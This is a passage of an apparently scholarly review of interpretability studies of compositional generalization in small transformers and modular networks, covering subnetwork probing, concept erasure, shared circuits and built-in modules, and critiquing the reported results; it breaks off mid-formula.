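A network can do badly on new combinations even though some of its weights, run without the rest, do well on them. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2025) reports this in small transformers that translate or parse English sentences. On one kind of new combination, the whole model got about half of the sentences right, while a subnetwork got over 90%. However, Kumon and Yanaka used examples of the new combinations to find that subnetwork, so their method can't predict how a model will handle them.

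### Phrases in new positions

Kumon and Yanaka trained transformers with three encoder layers, which read the sentence, and three decoder layers, which produce the output. Some learned to translate English into Japanese, and others learned semantic parsing, which turns a sentence into a logical formula, as in COGS. They all started from random weights, because pretraining data would already have contained the structures that were supposed to be new, a problem Kim and colleagues had warned about.

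What is new in the test is the position of phrases such as "on the table". In training, these prepositional phrases only modify direct objects. Each test pattern attaches them to a noun in another role:

| Example | Role of the noun that the phrase modifies | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| The child broke a cup on the table. | direct object | training |
| The friend gave the girl in the room a hat. | indirect object | test only |
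| The friend in the room broke a cup. | subject | test only |

The subject pattern is harder, perhaps partly because it puts the phrase near the start of the sentence, where the phrase never occurs in training. A model that fails on this pattern may therefore have trouble with the position as well as the grammatical role.

To look for a subnetwork that handles a pattern, Kumon and Yanaka used subnetwork probing, a method that Steven Cao and colleagues published in 2021. Like the mask method of Csordás and colleagues, it freezes the network, learns which weights to keep and penalizes each one it keeps. For each weight it draws a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and computes

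*s* = σ((log(*U* / (1 − *U*)) + θ) / β)

*z* = min(1, max(0, 1.2*s* − 0.1)),

where θ is a learned number, β is a temperature and *z* is the value that multiplies the weight. Because the second line stretches *s* and then clips it, *z* is exactly 0 when *s* is below about 0.08 and exactly 1 when *s* is above about 0.92. In between it changes smoothly with θ. After training, a threshold turns every *z* into 0 or 1.

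The bigger difference from the SCAN experiment is in the data used to train the masks. Csordás and colleagues used ordinary training examples. Kumon and Yanaka instead split the sentences of each new pattern into two parts, trained the mask on one part and tested the subnetwork on the other. Their masks therefore keep whatever weights handle the new pattern best.

The table gives the percentage of outputs that were exactly right, averaged over three runs:

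| Task | Network | Familiar patterns | Indirect-object pattern | Subject pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | whole model | 99.9 | 47.0 | 0.0 |
| Translation | indirect-object subnetwork | 99.8 | 91.4 | – |
| Translation | subject subnetwork | 96.5 | – | 57.0 |
| Parsing | whole model | 99.8 | 55.3 | 0.1 |
| Parsing | indirect-object subnetwork | 94.3 | 91.2 | – |
| Parsing | subject subnetwork | 98.3 | – | 12.4 |

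The results are consistent across the two tasks for the indirect object but not for the subject, and the subject's 57.0% in translation has a spread of ±18.8 points between runs.

These subnetworks keep between 50% and 71% of the weights in every layer, and they still translate or parse almost all the familiar sentences. Each is a smaller version of the whole network that also handles one more pattern, not a module for a single subroutine, which is what Lepori and colleagues looked for. Pruning seems to have helped mainly by removing weights that interfered.

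### What the better subnetwork relies on

A subnetwork could get the new sentences right by applying a general rule about phrases or by using a trick that happens to work on them. Kumon and Yanaka tried to find out which by erasing grammatical information from the network and measuring how much accuracy fell.

Kumon and Yanaka used LEACE, a concept erasure method that Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. Suppose each word is labeled by whether it begins a phrase. If the internal vectors of words that begin a phrase differ on average from those of other words, a linear classifier, which decides by a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, can use the difference to predict the label. LEACE makes the smallest change to the vectors that prevents any linear classifier from doing better than giving the same answer every time. Kumon and Yanaka applied it to each layer from first to last,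 since later layers might otherwise recompute the information.

They erased information about where phrases begin and end (constituency) and about the grammatical relations between words (dependency). They did this first for whole sentences, then only for prepositional phrases attached to nouns in a particular role.

On the indirect-object pattern, Kumon and Yanaka found that completely erasing either kind of information reduced the subnetwork's accuracy to almost zero, except when they erased dependency information in the translation model. So the subnetwork uses grammar. But accuracy fell much less when they erased only the information about phrases that modify indirect objects. They argue that a fully compositional solution would have failed completely without this information, and conclude that the subnetwork also has another solution, which does not depend on the relevant grammar.

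Another possible explanation is that the model interprets "gave the girl in the room a hat" by representing "in the room" as modifying the noun before it, and separately representing "the girl" as the indirect object. Erasing the label for the combination need not remove either fact, and later layers might still combine them. This would be a compositional solution, and arguably a better one than having a special representation for modified indirect objects, but it would survive the narrow erasure. Kumon and Yanaka argue that information LEACE can't remove plays a negligible role, because erasing all the grammatical information was so damaging. That argument is less convincing for the narrow erasure, which leaves most of the grammar in place.

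For the subject pattern, removing only the constituency information about modified subjects hurt the subnetwork's accuracy almost as much as removing all constituency information. So when this subnetwork gets a sentence right, it seems to be using the grammar of the subject phrase.

Erasing the information about modified direct objects instead raised accuracy on the subject pattern considerably, especially in parsing. Kumon and Yanaka infer that the subnetwork had overfitted to phrases in direct-object position, the only position where they appeared in training. It could process a modified subject, but what it had learned about direct objects interfered.

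Their comparison between tasks is harder to follow. They report that erasing grammar hurt parsing less than it hurt translation, and take this to mean that the parsing models relied on grammar more. A smaller drop would normally suggest that the models relied on it less.

Kumon and Yanaka also checked whether erasure simply damaged the translation models. They trained a linear classifier to translate individual content words from the model's internal vectors, a task that requires no grammar. For the whole model, the classifier got every content word right in 90.1% of sentences before they erased constituency and 88.8% after. For the subject subnetwork, the figure fell from 88.0% to 81.2%. Erasure therefore did some unintended damage, but far too little to explain a drop to near zero on the main task.

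### A slow rule and an early shortcut

Kumon and Yanaka followed the models through 500 passes over the training data. Accuracy rose quickly on familiar patterns and slowly on the indirect-object pattern. In translation, the subnetwork kept improving on that pattern until the end, but the whole model improved only slightly. The model was apparently learning something useful that hardly affected its output. In parsing, the gap between the whole model and the subnetwork was much less noticeable, possibly because a logical formula shows a sentence's structure more explicitly than a translation does.

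When grammatical information was erased, the translation subnetwork's accuracy barely changed after the first 200 passes, so its later gains with that information intact must have depended on grammar. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the model learned a non-compositional solution early and kept it, while a compositional one developed gradually alongside it.

Adding hint sentences to the training data brought the whole model closer to the subnetwork. In these sentences, relative clauses modify both direct and indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl who laughed a hat". Prepositional phrases in the training data still modified only direct objects. The whole model's accuracy on the indirect-object pattern rose by about 40% in both tasks, which probably means 40 percentage points. Erasing the information about prepositional phrases on indirect objects removed most of this gain, so the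 gain seems to come from the grammatical rule. The same kind of transformer can therefore apply the rule across roles when its training data include a similar case.

### Two rules in one network

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) give the clearest example of a network that contains a good solution but does not use it. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, they trained transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules fit this pair. The hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, and the linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence.

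The two rules produce different questions from "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule correctly moves "does", while the linear rule moves "doesn't". In training, the models copied sentences of this type but never turned them into questions, so the test combines a familiar kind of sentence with a familiar operation.

Ahuja and colleagues took a model partway through training and pruned its attention heads, the components that move information between words. There were 48 heads, and the method could only keep or remove each one. They did this in three ways, using different data to choose the heads:

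| Heads chosen to do well on | Accuracy on the new questions |
|---|---|
| no pruning | 30% |
| the training examples | 23% |
| 100 examples of the new questions | 100% |
| the training examples, and badly on the new questions | 0% |

The last of these subnetworks still got every familiar question right, as the linear rule would. For each rule, the model therefore contained one subnetwork that followed it.

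In a simplified example with invented numbers, the heads for the hierarchical rule add 2 to the score for "does", and the heads for the linear rule override them by adding 3 to the score for "doesn't". The whole model answers "doesn't", but it would answer "does" without the linear heads. On familiar sentences both sets of heads raise the score for the same word, so neither the training error nor an ordinary test would show that they can conflict.

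In the SCAN experiment, the masked networks failed on new combinations, but these results make that failure weaker evidence that the SCAN networks lacked general rules. In the question task, pruning on training examples also produced a subnetwork that did badly on new combinations, although the model contained another that got all of them right. The results don't show that the SCAN networks had general rules.

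The two subnetworks can overlap. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) found no sign of distinct competing subnetworks in language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork extracted, including those that did not generalize at all, and several of the nine mainly linked words that occurred in both sentences. Kumon and Yanaka's subnetworks are so large that they probably also share many weights with any alternative subnetwork. Two subnetworks that each keep 60% of a layer's weights must share at least 20% of that layer's weights.

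Michael Hu, Chuan Shi and Tal Linzen also reported subnetworks that generalize compositionally, in a poster called "Compositional Cores", named after persistent attention patterns in these subnetworks. The poster appears in the programme of *The 7th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2024), but the workshop apparently did not publish the abstract in its proceedings, and no full version seems to have followed. The poster therefore adds little evidence that others can assess.

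### How much the mask learned by itself

Kumon and Yanaka's subnetwork scored 91% on sentences that were not used to train its mask, but the mask had been trained on other sentences of the same pattern. The model's weights had not been trained on that pattern. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the mask learning the pattern, rather than finding an ability that the model already had.

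Kumon and Yanaka address this by citing the earlier finding that subnetwork probing has low complexity, meaning that the mask itself can learn little of a task. But their mask has a separate setting for every weight, which gives it far more freedom than a choice among 48 heads. They do not report the control with randomly initialized networks that Lepori and colleagues used.

Two of their results suggest that the mask alone doesn't explain the subnetwork's success. Even with examples of the subject pattern to learn from, the mask reached only 12.4% in parsing, so it can't produce every behaviour it is trained for. The translation subnetwork also improved as the model's own training went on, so the mask's success depended on what the weights had learned. The mask may still have contributed, since one pattern may be easier for a mask to learn than the other, and a better-trained network also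 gives it better weights to select from.

The evidence from the question task is stronger. All three pruning methods failed on randomly initialized networks. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a subnetwork for the linear rule, even after trying 128 settings of the pruning method. When they instead added examples that fit only the linear rule, they could not find a fully hierarchical subnetwork. So in these experiments the search found a subnetwork for a rule only when the model had been trained on examples that all fit that rule. However, the task is easier, because it scores only the first word of each question, whereas Kumon and Yanaka required the whole output to be right.

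A similar control for translation would be to train a mask that attaches the phrase to the wrong noun, so that "in the room" describes the hat instead of the girl. If this mask also reached 90%, the original result would be weak evidence of what the model had learned. Experimenters could also train the mask on the indirect-object pattern and test the resulting subnetwork on modified subjects. A subnetwork that handled prepositional phrases in general should do well on both patterns, but Kumon and Yanaka report each subnetwork's accuracy only on its own pattern.

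### Why the subnetwork was not a forecast

Even if the mask only uncovers what the model has learned, finding a generalizing subnetwork this way does not predict how the model will behave. The search requires examples of the new combinations with the right answers, and anyone who has those can test the model directly. In the question task, the 100 examples used for pruning would have been enough to estimate the whole model's accuracy of 30% to within about nine percentage points.

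The subnetwork's existence also does not show what the whole model will do. About 9,000 steps into training, Ahuja and colleagues could already extract a subnetwork that got every new question right, when the whole model got only 5% right. The whole models later improved to about 75% on average, so such a subnetwork might be an early sign of generalization, although the linear subnetwork also remained and some runs ended well below others. In the translation models of Kumon and Yanaka, the whole model barely improved on the indirect-object pattern even as its subnetwork improved.

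A model may also generalize when pruning finds no subnetwork that does. Ahuja and colleagues trained models with different numbers of attention heads per layer. Those with one head answered about 70% of the new questions correctly on average, compared with about 60% for those with four. Yet pruning found both subnetworks in the four-head models and, on average, neither in the one-head models. The method may be partly responsible, since six layers with one head each allow only 64 subnetworks, while four heads per layer allow almost 17 million. Still, ranking these models by whether pruning found a generalizing subnetwork would have put them in the wrong order.

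## Circuits that are reused across tasks

Some trained networks reuse a circuit for more than one purpose, unlike the double-addition networks, which learned the same function twice. A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on a task. Studies have found reused circuits in three kinds of small transformer. A transformer that edits strings shares parts between operations it was trained on. Transformers that infer word meanings or add numbers also use shared parts on combinations absent from training. But the researchers chose models that do their tasks well, so these studies can't show how often a network shares parts and still fails at its task.

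### Ten operations on strings

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) looked for circuits shared across tasks in a transformer with 58 million weights. They trained it on PCFG SET, a dataset by Hupkes and colleagues in which each input names a string-editing operation and the one or two strings to apply it to.

| Operation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| copy | A B C D | A B C D |
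| echo | A B C D | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | A B C D | D C B A |
| swap | A B C D | D B C A |
| shift | A B C D | B C D A |
| append | A B, C D | A B C D |
| prepend | A B, C D | C D A B |
| remove_first | A B, C D | C D |
| remove_second | A B, C D | A B |

The training data also nest operations, so that one edits the output of another. When Mondorf and colleagues tested the operations separately, the model got at least 94% right on each one-string operation. Its lowest score was 83%, on prepend, which takes two strings.

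They then froze the model and trained a mask for each operation. This mask covers activations (the numbers that the model's attention and feedforward modules output) instead of weights. It replaces each activation *z* with

*z*′ = *mz* + (1 − *m*)*z̄*,

where *m* is 1 if the activation belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not, and *z̄* is its average over examples of the operation. Activations outside the circuit are therefore the same for every input and carry no information about it. The mask has to reproduce the full model's output probabilities while keeping as few activations as possible, and it settles on zeros and ones gradually, as in the odd-one-out study by Lepori and colleagues.

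Mondorf and colleagues checked the method on transformers compiled from hand-written programs for four of the operations, where they knew the correct circuits. The method recovered every neuron in those circuits. In the trained model, the circuits keep between 13% of the activations (for copy) and 39% (for prepend).

### Overlap and what it leaves open

Among the one-string operations, reverse and swap have the most similar circuits. Their IoMin, the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger one, is 0.62. Random circuits with the same number of activations in each module would score about 0.27, so reverse and swap share much more than chance would produce. The baseline matches sizes within each module because all the circuits draw heavily on the same modules, such as the last one that passes information from the encoder to the decoder. Matching only the overall size of each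 circuit, about 16% of the activations, would give a baseline of about 0.16, which is too low. Copy and prepend score 0.52, only slightly above their module-matched baseline of about 0.47.

Even when two circuits overlap well above chance, the amount of overlap is a poor guide to whether one can do the other's task. The reverse circuit contains 57% of the copy circuit but solves none of the copying problems, while the repeat circuit contains only 42% of it and solves 90%.

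*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found a similar problem in five language models with 2 to 4 billion weights. It built circuits from whole attention heads and feedforward blocks for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice knowledge questions. With one method of finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less (average IoU of 0.23) than the first method's circuits for different tasks (0.56).

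Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit appeared in the circuits of at least half of the examples. Mondorf and colleagues also work with single activations, so the results for large components may not apply to their circuits. Still, a large overlap between two circuits may just mean that both tasks use the same general-purpose parts of the network.

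### Running one operation's circuit on another

A more direct test is to run the circuit for one operation on another. Mondorf and colleagues score this by cross-task faithfulness, which measures how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's, with 1 for a perfect match. The copy circuit scores 0.64 on swap, but this overstates how much the two operations share, because swap changes only the first and last symbols and copying gets the rest right. At positions where the two operations give different outputs, the score is 0.01.

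Exact accuracy is easier to interpret. The table shows how often each circuit gets its own operation and copy right, with two ways of replacing the activations outside the circuit:

| Circuit | Own operation (averages) | Copy (averages) | Own operation (zeros) | Copy (zeros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat | 86% | 90% | 23% | 1% |
| echo | 93% | 83% | 76% | 1% |
| swap | 94% | 65% | 25% | 1% |
| reverse | 96% | 0% | 71% | 0% |

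The results with averages suggest that the circuits for repeat, echo and swap can also copy. But the copy circuit performs neither repeat nor echo correctly, although applying copy twice would be enough for repeat.

Mondorf and colleagues trained separate masks for replacement with zeros and with averages, and they rely on the averages because zeros can push a network far outside its normal range. This shift could explain the poor results for repeat and swap. It explains the echo result less well, because with zeros the echo circuit still gets 76% of its own problems right but almost never copies. Whether echo "contains" copy therefore depends partly on how the experimenter defines the circuit.

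They also combined pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that belongs to either one. The repeat circuit gets 6% of echo problems right and the reverse circuit gets none, but their union gets 78%. The swap and repeat circuits get 27% and 12% of reverse problems right, and their union gets 56%. However, accuracy on repeat problems falls from 86% to 0% in this second union.

The joined circuits' ability to perform echo is not composition in the usual sense, because repeating A B C D and reversing the result gives D C B A D C B A, whereas echo gives A B C D D. The full model had already learned echo, so joining the circuits probably restored enough of its activations for echo to work again. Mondorf and colleagues similarly suggest that the union moves the activations towards those of a task the model can already solve.

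The study also does not show that shared parts help with new combinations. The full model got 87.8% right on the dataset's official test set, but Mondorf and colleagues report no separate result for pairs of operations absent from training. Their data for each circuit contain only one operation, either alone or applied to its own output, so no circuit had to reverse a string and then echo it, for example.

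### A circuit for words with new meanings

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, traced a circuit in a small transformer that does face new combinations. Each problem defines some symbols as colours and others as functions that rearrange colours. The model has to work out the definitions from the problem itself, without any change to its weights. For example:

- A means red, B means blue and D means pink.
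- B S D means pink blue pink.
- What does A S B mean?

In the definition, S gives the colour of the symbol after it, then the colour of the symbol before it, then the first of these again. The answer is therefore blue red blue. The circuit reaches it in three steps:

1. It turns the definition into positions. D is the third symbol in B S D and B is the first, so "pink blue pink" becomes "third, first, third".
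2. It attaches positions to the colours in the question. A is first in A S B and B is third, so red gets the label "first" and blue gets "third".
3. It reads the positions from the definition one at a time and outputs the colour with the matching label.

Attention heads in the circuit copy information between symbols. In the first step, one head gives each colour in the definition the position of its symbol, while another gives it the position of S. Comparing the two shows whether the symbol comes before or after S. When Tang and colleagues removed either head, the position labels became unclear later in the circuit, but the labels remained when they kept both and removed all the other heads in the encoder.

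They also edited the circuit to see whether the output would change as predicted. Swapping the position labels of the two symbols in the question should make the model choose the wrong colour of the two. The main output head did shift its attention to the other colour, and accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. Randomly shuffling the labels did not have this systematic effect. Accuracy fell no further because other heads do similar work. Removing any single head barely changed accuracy, so ablating heads one at a time might have suggested that none of them mattered.

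The model scored 94% on 2,000 test problems after training on 10,000 others. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports 98%. A second model, with more layers and fewer heads per layer, scored 96.0% on problems with functions of up to five arguments, and Tang and colleagues found much the same circuit in it.

The test problems combine definitions in new ways, but they may not contain new kinds of function. In the first model's problems, a function has one or two arguments and an output of two to five colours, which allows at most 64 patterns. The training problems contain at least 20,000 function definitions, so they probably include every pattern many times with other symbols. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* raised the same concern about Lake and Baroni's earlier model, which the first model follows.

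The circuit itself is better evidence than the score. It applies any rearrangement by following positions, and Tang and colleagues could not use a linear classifier to identify from the model's activations which function the model was applying. This suggests that the model does not store a separate solution for each pattern. A search for one module per function might therefore find nothing in a network that generalizes well, because this network divides its work by step rather than by function.

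Training left the model little alternative to reusing one circuit, because S can mean something different in every problem and weights that worked for only one meaning would be of little use. The circuit is also narrow, since accuracy fell to chance when Tang and colleagues wrote S A B instead of A S B.

### One adder for numbers and variables

*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) tested more directly whether a network uses the same part in two contexts. Its transformer adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Each number can appear directly or through a variable. For example, given *c* = 1, *b* = 17 and *a* = 42, the correct answer to *b* + 19 is 36.

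They withheld two kinds of combination from training:

- About 30% of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers. If 1 + 3 was missing, so was every version of it that used a variable for the 1 or the 3.
- Some positions for variables. A few variables appeared on only one side of the plus sign in training and had to work on the other side in the test.

The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a single feedforward block. The first layer attaches each variable's name to the number assigned to it. The second layer fetches the two numbers to be added, either directly or by matching the variable's name. The feedforward block then receives approximately

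*V*(*x*) + *V*(*y*),

where *x* and *y* are the numbers and *V* is the second layer's transformation of a number into a vector.

Exoo and colleagues found that the block receives very similar input vectors for the same sum with and without variables, so it can't be using separate adders for plain numbers and variables. They also cut out the rest of the network and gave the block *V*(*x*) + *V*(*y*) for every pair of numbers, including the withheld pairs. It made two errors, an accuracy of 99.94%.

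Here, a number has the same initial vector wherever it appears, and the same attention weights carry it to the adder. The double-addition networks lacked this sharing because they had separate input weights for each pair of numbers.

The whole network got 99.4% of the withheld number pairs right and 99.6% of the sums with variables in new positions. The first test might be easier than it looks, because Exoo and colleagues don't list 3 + 1 among the forms they removed along with 1 + 3, and the adder can't tell the two apart because it receives the sum of two vectors. But in another experiment, they found that the network could learn all the direct sums from about a quarter of the pairs. If they chose those pairs at random, more than half of the sums would have been missing from training in both orders, so the adder does seem to generalize.

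The network learned to add two variables reliably only when such sums were at least about a fifth as common in training as sums of plain numbers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a network can learn addition and variables separately and then combine them without any examples of the combination.

### When the adder works but the sum fails

The network could add plain numbers after about 5,000 training steps, and its accuracy on familiar uses of variables jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400. At step 14,500 it still failed completely on sums with the variable *b* on its unfamiliar side, but it solved them by about step 16,000.

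Exoo and colleagues traced the delay to the network's attention, not the adder. The network attended too little to *b* in the first layer and so failed to fetch its number in the second. Its answers improved once it attended more to *b*. In a second training run, the same thing happened with another variable.

So for thousands of steps, the network had a working adder that it used for both plain numbers and variables, yet it failed on one kind of new combination. A researcher who looked only at the shared adder would have wrongly predicted success. They would also have needed to check whether the network could route *b* to the adder from its new position.

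### Reuse on familiar and unseen combinations

The three studies differ in how closely they connect reuse to new combinations:

| Study | Evidence of reuse | Where the researchers found it | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mondorf and colleagues | circuits overlap, and some can do another operation | operations the model had practised | no separate result |
| Tang and colleagues | the same heads apply many different functions | new problems, probably with familiar patterns | 94% |
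| Exoo and colleagues | one adder receives nearly the same input with and without variables | familiar and withheld sums | 99.4% and 99.6% |

Only the studies of word meanings and addition show both reuse and compositional generalization in the same network. They also trace how the shared part produces the correct answer, so reuse is plausibly part of the reason these networks succeed.

This does not show how well reuse predicts success in other networks. Suppose 50 out of 100 networks handle new combinations, and all 50 share a part across contexts. Reuse predicts success perfectly if none of the other 50 share a part this way, and not at all if they all do. Someone who examines only the successful networks can't tell these cases apart. Any score meant to predict generalization, such as the proposed Compositional Modularity Index, therefore also needs to be tested on networks that fail.

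Partial reuse can also lead to failure. When *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* taught new facts to transformers that could already chain two facts, the models could often use a new fact as the first link but not as the second. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews earlier work on larger language models, including evidence from Merullo and colleagues (2024) that two tasks share steps. It concludes that reuse can happen, but that researchers should not assume either its presence or its absence in a new setting.

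*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) comes closer to the comparison we need because it includes many failures. It tested 13 language models on arithmetic problems written in numerals and in words, and measured how much each model's most important 1% of units overlapped between the two formats.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with numerals (IoU) | Correlation between overlap and accuracy |
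|---|---|---|---|
| numerals | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Models that shared more of their circuit between arithmetic in numerals and arithmetic in English words were more accurate in English. This is some evidence that reuse predicts success, but it is unclear which causes which. If a model can't process a problem in Italian, the units that matter most for its answer may have little to do with arithmetic, so the low overlap could be a result of the failure. More capable models might also have higher overlap and higher accuracy for other reasons. And since the pretraining data may have included arithmetic in words, the scores do not measure only the ability to handle new combinations.

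## Networks with modules built in

A correlation like the one between shared circuits and accuracy in arithmetic does not establish the cause. An experimenter can test for a causal effect by building modules into one network, leaving them out of a similar one, and training both on the same data. In several such comparisons, built-in modules improved performance on new combinations when the division between them matched the task. Training alone produced such a division much less reliably, and wiring a network into separate groups often did little to give the groups separate functions.

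### How finely to divide a network

Neural module networks answer a question about an image by running several small networks, one for each step. For "Is the green object left of the 2?", one module finds the green object, another finds the 2 and a third compares their positions. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix, 2021) tested how specialized the modules should be and where the network should be divided.

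Their networks have three stages: an image encoder that extracts features, intermediate modules that carry out the steps, and a classifier that gives the answer. At each stage they used one of these arrangements:

- All: a single module handles every step.
- Group: each family of steps has its own module, for example one for everything to do with colour.
- Sub-task: each individual step has its own module, so "green" and "red" have different ones.

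They supplied the correct sequence of steps for every question, so that mistakes in the sequence would not affect the comparison.

The first tests used images of handwritten digits that vary in category, colour, size and lighting, which gives 450 combinations. The training images included every category, colour, size and lighting condition, but only some of the combinations. All the networks got close to 100% on familiar combinations. On new ones, the networks with a grouped image encoder did best, and those with a single module at every stage did worst. Some of the gaps were about 15 percentage points. The most finely divided networks, which had a separate module for every sub-task, did clearly worse than those with grouped encoders.

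The location of the division also mattered, as grouping only the image encoder worked clearly better than grouping only the two later stages. D'Amario and colleagues repeated two of the tests with ten times as many training images but the same combinations, and the results did not improve, so the finest division didn't perform worse simply because each of its modules had too few examples.

One possible reason is that the modules in the finest division are specialized but not reused. A module that only answers questions about green has to learn from those questions alone that size and lighting don't matter, whereas a module for all colours can learn this once from questions about any colour. The double-addition networks had a similar problem, since practice on one pair of numbers did not help with the other. D'Amario and colleagues do not establish the mechanism.

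They then applied the idea to CLEVR-CoGenT, a dataset of questions about three-dimensional scenes. Cubes and cylinders each appear in a limited set of colours, and the two sets are swapped between training and test. The researchers took an existing module network and replaced its single image encoder with eight, for groups such as colours, shapes and counting. The table gives accuracy in percent:

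| Questions | Single encoder | Grouped encoders |
|---|---|---|
| all, familiar combinations | 98.0 | 94.4 |
| all, new combinations | 73.2 | 77.3 |
| What shape is it? (new) | 40 | 52 |
| What colour is it? (new) | 60 | 67 |
| Are they the same size? (new) | 75 | 88 |
| Are they the same shape? (new) | 89 | 79 |

Grouping raised accuracy by about four points on new combinations, but lowered it by almost as much on familiar ones and made shape comparisons worse. Every encoder still receives the whole image, so the shape encoder can learn to use colour as a clue to shape. That clue gives wrong answers when the colours are swapped, and the grouped network's 52% accuracy suggests that it still relies on colour to some extent.

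D'Amario and colleagues also used SQOOP, a dataset of questions about the relative positions of two objects. When each training image contained only the two objects named in the question, using separate intermediate modules for each sub-task raised accuracy on new pairs from 84% to 88.5%. With five objects in each image, accuracy was above 99% with or without separate modules, leaving almost no room for improvement.

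### Leaving the division to training

D’Amario and colleagues chose their groups by hand. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, measured what happens when training has to decide which module does what. In their simplest task, each example consists of two numbers and a label that names one of 2 to 32 rules. Every rule combines the two numbers with its own weights. They compared four systems:

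- Single network: one network handles all the rules.
- Modular: there are as many modules as rules. Each module gives an answer and a score that determines how much its answer counts.
- Modular with separate routing: another network looks only at the rule's label and decides how much each module counts.
- Perfectly specialized: the experimenters assign one module to each rule.

Given enough capacity, the single network can represent any function that the modular system can, and the modular system can represent any function that the perfectly specialized one can. If they perform differently, the reason is what training finds, not what the systems could represent. The table shows how often each system had the lowest error when the numbers came from a different distribution than in training:

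| System | Classification tasks | Regression tasks |
|---|---|---|
| perfectly specialized | 82.4% | 70.4% |
| modular with separate routing | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| modular | 0% | 0.8% |
| single network | 0% | 0% |

When Mittal and colleagues compared only the ordinary modular system and the single network, the modular system still did better in 83.2% of the classification comparisons and all of the regression ones. So modules helped even when training assigned them poorly, but much less than they could have. Training left some modules underused and did not closely match the others to single rules. With more rules, both problems got worse and perfect specialization helped more.

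Mittal and colleagues changed the range of the numbers in these tests but left withholding combinations of rules to future work. The tests are therefore good evidence about whether modules specialize, but only indirect evidence about compositional generalization.

A newer approach makes modules compete. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) sends each input to only a few groups of neurons, and reports that the groups' activity comes to correlate with particular classes of input, with little loss of accuracy. This may not be the kind of specialization required to handle new combinations, since the toy detector network also had specialized parts and still failed on "jump twice".

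### Separate wiring with mixed functions

A designer could avoid the assignment problem by giving each module its own input and limiting the connections between modules. But in Béna and Goodman's digit task, two groups of neurons wired this way specialized strongly only when the connections between them were extremely sparse.

An earlier version of the study, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, shows how sparse the connections between groups had to be for the groups to specialize. Each group had 100 neurons, so 10,000 connections were possible in each direction. On two of the three measures, the groups began to specialize only when the structural modularity *Q* exceeded 0.49, out of a maximum of 0.5, which corresponds to fewer than about 100 connections in each direction. At *Q* = 0.35, which allows roughly 1,800, there could be little or no specialization, although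 the wiring was still highly modular. The third measure, based on weight masks, began to rise at a lower *Q* but did not increase much until *Q* was around 0.4.

In the later version, Béna and Goodman varied the task and the size of the groups. The groups did not specialize when the digits were strongly correlated, because a group that can recognize one digit can then predict the other fairly well. Specialization was considerably weaker when both groups received both digits, and it then occurred mainly when each group was too small to recognize two digits by itself.

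This seems to conflict with the weight-mask study, in which small networks shared more weights between functions. But those networks were undivided, so a shortage of weights forced functions to share them. When a network has two groups of neurons, a shortage of neurons can prevent either group from doing both jobs, so the groups have to divide the work.

Specialization also changed as the network processed a pair of images, depending on when and how much the groups communicated. A single score for a trained network can miss these changes. Béna and Goodman did not directly test whether their networks could recombine what they had learned. But if generalization requires specialized modules, *Q* would predict it poorly.

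### How complete the separation has to be

In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023) worked out mathematically when modules make a network generalize systematically. They used deep linear networks, in which each layer only computes weighted sums, because the course of their training can be calculated exactly.

One of their tasks has eight objects, each large or small, square or circular, and red or blue. The network receives these three features, coded as +1 or −1, and a unique identifier for the object, such as its position. It has to produce a series of left and right turns that depends only on the features, and a memorized behaviour that is different for every object.

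The network can get the turns right on all eight objects by computing them from the features, looking them up by identifier, or doing some of both. Only the features help with a new object, because its identifier never appeared in training.

Learning from the features also requires much less data. Learning the turns by identifier requires all eight objects, but with the features alone, three can be enough. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight objects. In 24 of them, two objects are opposites, such as a large red square and a small blue circle. The codes of opposites are negatives of each other, so the second adds no information. The other 32 choices, or 57%, are sufficient. With four objects, only 6 of the 70 choices fail, so 91% are sufficient.

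In mathematical terms, the relation between features and turns has rank 3, while the whole dataset has rank 8. Jarvis and colleagues define systematic generalization as learning such a lower-rank part separately from the rest. They analysed three ways of dividing the network:

| Division | Does it learn the turns from the features alone? |
|---|---|
| no division | no |
| separate modules for turns and memorized behaviours, each receiving all inputs | no, but it comes closer |
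| separate modules, with features going only to one and identifiers only to the other | yes |

The undivided network fails because gradient descent strengthens any input that correlates with the correct output, and the identifiers correlate with the turns as well as the features do. From the equations in the paper, one can calculate how much of the output comes from the features once training on all eight objects is complete:

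2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + *kr*²),

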